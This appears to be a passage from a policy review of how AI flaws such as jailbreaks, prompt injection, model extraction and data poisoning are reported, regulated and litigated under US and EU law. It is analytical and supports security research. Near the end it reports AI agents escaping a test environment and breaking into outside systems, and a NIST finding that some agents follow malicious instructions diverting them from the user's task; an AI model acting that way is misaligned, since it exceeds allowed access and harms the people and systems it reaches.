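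### Is "vulnerability" too narrow?

A hiring model that rejects qualified women may do serious harm without an attacker or a security breach. Spring and colleagues put fairness outside the scope of their paper. But several workshop participants thought AI vulnerabilities were in some respects more like algorithmic bias than software bugs. Both can result from poor data and bad design choices, and bias researchers had studied how those choices harm people. The report therefore recommends that people who study attacks on AI consult bias researchers (Recommendation 1.3).

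Bias researchers had already borrowed the bug bounty from computer security. In 2021, Twitter offered a bounty to outsiders who found bias in one of its algorithms, and Musser and colleagues note that most AI bounties up to then had concerned fairness and bias.

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose a dedicated process for reporting AI flaws, including those unrelated to security. Developers would publish an expanded "model card", a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works, and people could report cases where the model doesn't match its card. The list of reportable problems could grow as people discovered new kinds of harm. An independent panel would settle disagreements between developers and the people who report flaws.

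The panel addresses a weakness in current practice, which lets a company decide that a reported jailbreak of its own product doesn't count as one. The CVE board discussed a similar idea for ordinary bugs in October 2025. Some members suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision on disputed records. Others preferred the present policy, where the record gives both sides and users judge for themselves.

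*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes broadening software security practices to cover AI flaws. It calls for a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of conduct for the researchers who look for them. It also recommends that developers of general-purpose AI run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and safe harbors for researchers. Reports would be passed to everyone affected through a shared system, since a jailbreak for one company's model often works on another's.

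The main practical difficulty is proving that a flaw exists. One malicious request was enough to demonstrate React's bug, and a developer could repeat it. Showing that a hiring model is biased takes many comparable cases rather than one rejected applicant, and the person who checks the report needs to understand statistics. Sending such reports to the CVE programme would add unfamiliar work to teams that already have backlogs.

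Longpre and colleagues' plan largely avoids this problem, because developers would receive the reports and most reports would not need a CVE number. The plan keeps private reporting and coordinated response but applies them to more kinds of problem, so it is closer to recommendation 1.2 than the word "flaw" suggests. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee depart further from the workshop's view that separate processes were unnecessary.

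### Which reports do AI companies accept?

Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no disclosure policy and only 18 per cent mentioned risks specific to AI. Policies generally accepted reports of unauthorised data access and model extraction, but often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

Like the CVE group's draft guidance, the vendors' choices favor problems that look like conventional security flaws. There is a reasonable case for excluding hallucinations, since users could report thousands a day and no single report would help much. Excluding jailbreaks is harder to justify. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked a technique that outside researchers had found, and a company without a channel for such reports may first hear of a technique when somebody publishes it. A written policy also doesn't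 show how quickly a company replies or whether it fixes anything.

FLARE-AI, a 2026 project on reporting AI flaws, addresses the problem of where to send a report. Its developers surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Their design routes one report to several recipients, so someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models would not have to find and fill in five different forms. This increases the risk of leaks, since more organisations must keep the flaw secret during an embargo.

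### A trusted forum for sharing threats

Other industries already have the kind of forum proposed in recommendation 2.1. Members of these information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) exchange warnings in confidence. Spring and colleagues cite the health care ISAC, which helped medical device makers learn to handle vulnerabilities.

The US government has moved slowly towards a centre for sharing information about AI security threats. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a playbook on how companies could voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with it and how it would use that information. That summer, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), as Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026 the centre was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", and a senior CISA official knew of no completion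 date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). It does not appear to have opened since.

The White House launched a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE in July 2026, but it covers vulnerabilities that AI finds in other software. It brings AI developers together with operators of essential services such as hospitals, banks and energy networks, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains that the order behind it tells officials to coordinate scanning, validate the findings and prioritise patches. GOLD EAGLE is not open to the public, and McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* says it remains to be seen how it will work.

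CISA, which wrote the 2025 playbook, has been absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. Experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (2026) said the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026). The workshop, by contrast, had wanted a forum for dealing with attacks on AI systems.

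## What do the law and governments require, forbid and support?

Companies that accept reports of jailbreaks or share what they know about attacks mostly do so voluntarily. When the workshop met, the United States had no comprehensive AI law, and Musser and colleagues did not expect one soon. They argue that existing law already covers AI security, including criminal, consumer protection, privacy, contract and negligence law, though courts and regulators have not made clear how it applies. They want lawmakers to extend cybersecurity law to AI. That law has separate security rules for health data, financial information, critical infrastructure and software bought by the federal government, but most companies have no clear statutory duty.

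### Why courts have given so little guidance

*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) discusses attacks such as altering a cheque so that a bank's image-recognition software reads a larger amount. If the bank sues the software's maker for negligence, it must first show that the maker owed it a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Even then, the economic loss rule generally blocks negligence claims for purely financial losses, which courts leave to contract law, and the maker may well have excluded all guarantees from the contract.

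If an attacker extracts customers' records from a model, customers who sue in federal court must show that they suffered a concrete injury in order to have standing. Those whose data leaked but who haven't yet lost anything may be unable to show this. Because of obstacles like these, judges almost never decide whether a company's security was good enough, so clear standards have not developed even for ordinary software.

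Machine learning adds further difficulties. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues found no industry standard that would help a court tell careful from negligent development. Responsibility is also hard to trace. For example, a drone maker might take a model from academic researchers, convert it to a different software framework and run it on a commercial cloud service. If an adversarial example made the drone crash into someone, the economic loss rule would not protect the defendants, but it is unclear which of them would be to blame.

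### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair" and "deceptive" business practices. It claims this power covers companies that fail to protect customer data with "reasonable" security, and has brought scores of cases on that basis. Musser and colleagues thought the FTC could apply the same reasoning to AI. A company might act unfairly by deploying a model with weaknesses it should have anticipated, or deceptively by advertising such a model as robust.

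The unfairness argument is legally weaker. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), one appeals court effectively held that the FTC's power extends to cybersecurity. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another court assumed this without deciding it. Shortly before the workshop, the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that in "extraordinary cases" agencies cannot make rules on major economic questions without clear authorisation from Congress. That case was about rules, but Musser and colleagues warn that its logic might also apply when the FTC takes action against a single company.

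The FTC has since used the deception argument against IntelliVision, which makes face recognition software. Its December 2024 complaint said that the company lacked adequate evidence for several claims, including that nobody could trick its software with a photo or video. IntelliVision settled, so the case set no precedent. An advantage of deception cases is that the FTC can compare a company's claims with its evidence and doesn't need a security standard. But a company can avoid such a case by making no claims about security.

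### European duties

The European Union's AI Act covers attacks on AI systems. Musser and colleagues quote a draft that required high-risk systems to have measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning and adversarial examples. The final Act, adopted in 2024, keeps this requirement and adds attacks on confidentiality and on the pre-trained components that developers build on. The Act set August 2026 as the date these duties would start for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The wording is general, so developers still have to work out which defences are enough.

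Under separate rules that have applied since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test their models by attacking them, secure them, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Its final draft included competitive bug bounties and secure channels for outsiders to report security issues, according to a HackerOne statement quoted by Enterprise Security Tech.

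The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, with or without AI. This includes a phone with face unlock, but mostly excludes services that people use only through a browser. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. From December 2027, they must also have a policy on coordinated disclosure. The reporting duty makes it harder for companies to keep quiet about attacks, but it applies only once they know of one, so it does little about companies that choose not to look for them.

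### Does tricking a model count as hacking?

The main US law against attackers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond one's authorised access, and thereby obtaining information. It also forbids intentionally damaging a computer by sending it a "program, information, code, or command". The Act defines damage as any harm to the "integrity or availability" of data or of a computer system. Victims can also sue under the Act.

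Many attacks on AI involve no break-in, so it is often unclear whether either offence applies. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examines the main types of attack. Its example is a legitimate customer of an online machine learning service who knows nothing about how the model works and is bound by terms of service that forbid reverse engineering and disruption.

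At the time, appeals courts disagreed about when such a customer "exceeds authorized access". Four courts, covering states such as Texas and Illinois, took the broad view that using a system for an improper purpose was enough. An improper purpose usually meant one that broke an agreement or the terms of service. Three other courts, covering states such as New York and California, took the narrow view that the user had to get past a technical barrier.

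| Attack | Access offence, narrow view | Access offence, broad view | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | No | No | No |
| Model inversion or membership inference | No | Possible | No |
| Model extraction | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming a model to do another task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a model as someone downloads it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
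| Exploiting a bug in the surrounding software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow view, and it largely did in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had permission to use a police database, but he searched it for money, which was not a permitted purpose. The Court held that this did not exceed his authorised access. Someone who breaks terms of service that only restrict how information is used therefore does not exceed authorised access either. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract, and not just a technical barrier, can put part of a system off limits.

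Someone who puts tape on a stop sign never accesses the car's computer, so only the damage offence could apply. The 2018 paper argued that the offence might apply, because the tape could count as code that damages the car. The 2020 paper shares two authors with the earlier one but concluded that adversarial examples generally cause no damage in the legal sense, because nothing is deleted or corrupted and the system still works.

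On that reading, "integrity" has a narrower meaning in law than in security engineering, where Dempsey and Grotto counted any wrong result as a loss of integrity. The 2020 analysis is inconsistent, because it treats reprogramming as damage even though that attack also consists only of unusual queries and leaves the model unchanged. In one demonstration, such queries made an image classifier count squares.

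Musser and colleagues think taping the sign would be hard to prosecute under the CFAA, but that this would hardly matter. If it caused a crash that hurt somebody, prosecutors could bring a charge such as endangerment. For attacks that cost money, wire fraud law covers more than the CFAA does.

Those alternatives are less helpful against model extraction. Researchers had copied image-recognition models from companies including Microsoft, IBM and Google with more than 80 per cent accuracy, for less than $3. Under the narrow view, neither CFAA offence applies, because the attacker only queries the model and learns from its outputs. Copyright protects how code is written but not what it does, so a rebuilt model probably doesn't infringe it. Trade secret law may help, but only if the owner took reasonable precautions. Terms of service can forbid copying, but they don't bind a stranger who later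 obtains the copy.

### What the courts have done since

Musser and colleagues advised waiting to see how the courts handled such questions. A test seemed likely in 2025, when OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued three competitors. It accused the first, Pathway Medical, of using stolen medical credentials to access OpenEvidence's product and then prompting the product to reveal its hidden instructions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). The claims included computer fraud, and Pathway replied that the CFAA does not apply to public websites. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* describes a second suit, which alleged that engineers at Doximity, a network for doctors, had posed as doctors to access proprietary code.

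OpenEvidence dropped the first suit after Doximity bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It then settled with the third competitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). It and Doximity settled their dispute in October 2026, according to Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026). None of the cases reached a verdict on whether prompt injection is hacking. Even a verdict against Pathway might have done little to answer that question, because entering a system with stolen credentials is a conventional form of unauthorised access.

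The Ninth Circuit issued the first appeals court decision on AI agents and computer-access law on 4 August 2026, according to Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026). Amazon had told the AI company Perplexity to keep its Comet browser, which can shop for users, off Amazon's site. A lower court ordered Perplexity to comply, and the Ninth Circuit overturned that order.

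The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the user, rather than Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the user's own browser contacts Amazon while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send back instructions. The judges also did not want to stretch a criminal law far beyond its anti-hacking purpose, though they limited the ruling to the facts before them. Crocker (2026), in *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF*, welcomed the ruling as a commonsense technical reading of the law. The ruling is mixed news for researchers, since the same reasoning makes the person directing an AI agent responsible for which computers it accesses.

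Musser and colleagues do not discuss whether the law covers break-ins by AI agents, a question that also arose that summer. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had done something similar. The models had been told that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had left them connected to real systems. Most commentators thought violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act unlikely, partly because it requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in.

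### New crimes or new protections?

Recommendation 3.2 advises against amending anti-hacking law to cover attacks on AI. Critics have long complained that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is too broad, and a crime of "AI hacking" could easily be too broad as well. Legislators would have to distinguish patterned glasses that a burglar wears to fool an AI system from ordinary sunglasses. Siva Kumar and colleagues add that broad rules mostly deter careful researchers, since criminals ignore terms of service. A narrow law gives companies more reason to build technical defences.

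*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a review by the disclosure advocates Disclose.io, examined ten bills on advanced AI in seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They regulate large developers, and none creates a new offence for researchers.

None of the ten protects researchers either. The review, which is about people who use AI to test other systems, warns that some of the bills could indirectly hinder that testing. Several require developers to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks that could kill dozens of people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No authorised security test comes close to that level of harm, but a developer with such a duty has another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. Connecticut's law reduces the problem by defining a cyberattack as unauthorised, which excludes tests that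 the system's owner has approved, but developers can still treat those tests as misuse.

People who test AI models have some protection from federal prosecution. In May 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors to decline Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against people doing good-faith security research. But a policy is weaker than a law, because the department can change it and companies can still sue. The policy may also leave out people who test models for discrimination or toxic output, because that is not necessarily "security" research, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

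Those researchers also worried about Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. They asked the Copyright Office for an exemption covering research on the trustworthiness of generative AI. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency supported an exemption, citing academics who said the law discouraged their work. The office refused in October 2024. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from Section 1201.

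An official said the Copyright Office's refusal was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The office's reasoning helped researchers more than its decision did because, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains, the office said that using jailbreak prompts, getting around rate limits and opening a new account after a ban do not by themselves violate Section 1201. Bypassing encryption for research unrelated to security probably still violates it.

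A company can nevertheless ban researchers or sue them for breach of contract. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House they would encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, but few had kept the promise almost a year later, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says companies' terms still prohibited jailbreaking a model, even to assess threats to national security. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbor.

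HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research in January. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, organisations that adopt it authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and promise not to take legal action. This promise deals directly with contracts and lawsuits, which the Copyright Office could not do, but it binds only the organisations that make it. HackerOne had also asked the Justice Department to clarify how the 2022 policy applies to AI, according to CyberScoop.

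The researchers' objection is therefore compatible with most of the argument for recommendation 3.2. The workshop opposed new laws to punish attacks on AI. Researchers want a legal defence, which would narrow existing law, so the worry about creating overbroad crimes is no reason to refuse one. Waiting for the courts appeals less to researchers than to legislators, because someone must be sued or prosecuted before a court can rule.

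### Guidance, tools and testing

The report recommends that US agencies explain how AI security fits their existing powers and set concrete minimum standards (Recommendation 3.1). A 2019 executive order required agencies to document any authority they might have over AI, but many declined to respond or gave superficial answers. The car safety regulator's 2022 cybersecurity guidance mentioned machine learning only once, although much of its advice also applied to AI systems.

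Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, has since become much more specific. In March 2025 NIST updated its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, including prompt injection, and ways to mitigate them. In December 2025 it released a draft profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, which is close to what Dempsey and Grotto had asked for in 2021. But NIST's guidance is voluntary, and NIST cannot tell companies which regulator will act if they ignore it.

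By 2023, Congress had funded AI research through laws such as the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and officials often described the purpose as "basic" research. In Recommendation 4.2, Musser and colleagues say this should include security research, because companies may invest too little in it. They particularly want public money to support open-source defensive tools, because popular machine learning libraries made it easy to build hundreds of kinds of model but offered little support for common defences. Britain's AI Security Institute has released Inspect, a free testing tool that helps developers measure weaknesses in models, though they still need other tools to fix them.

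Developers also can't tell from written standards whether a particular model is secure, so Musser and colleagues asked governments for test beds or audits (recommendation 4.3). They cited two examples. NIST ran an ongoing, voluntary test that developers of face recognition could use to check for bias. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had paid for a virtual test bed, a toolbox and a set of benchmark data for attacks on machine learning.

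Governments now run their own security tests of leading language models. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure of these models were, on average, 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. The workshop wanted governments to make such comparisons repeatedly over time. It also suggested choosing a few high-risk uses of AI and giving vendors tools to check their own products for the flaws that matter in those uses. A bank, for example, can learn little from a general test of language models about whether an applicant could fool its lending model.
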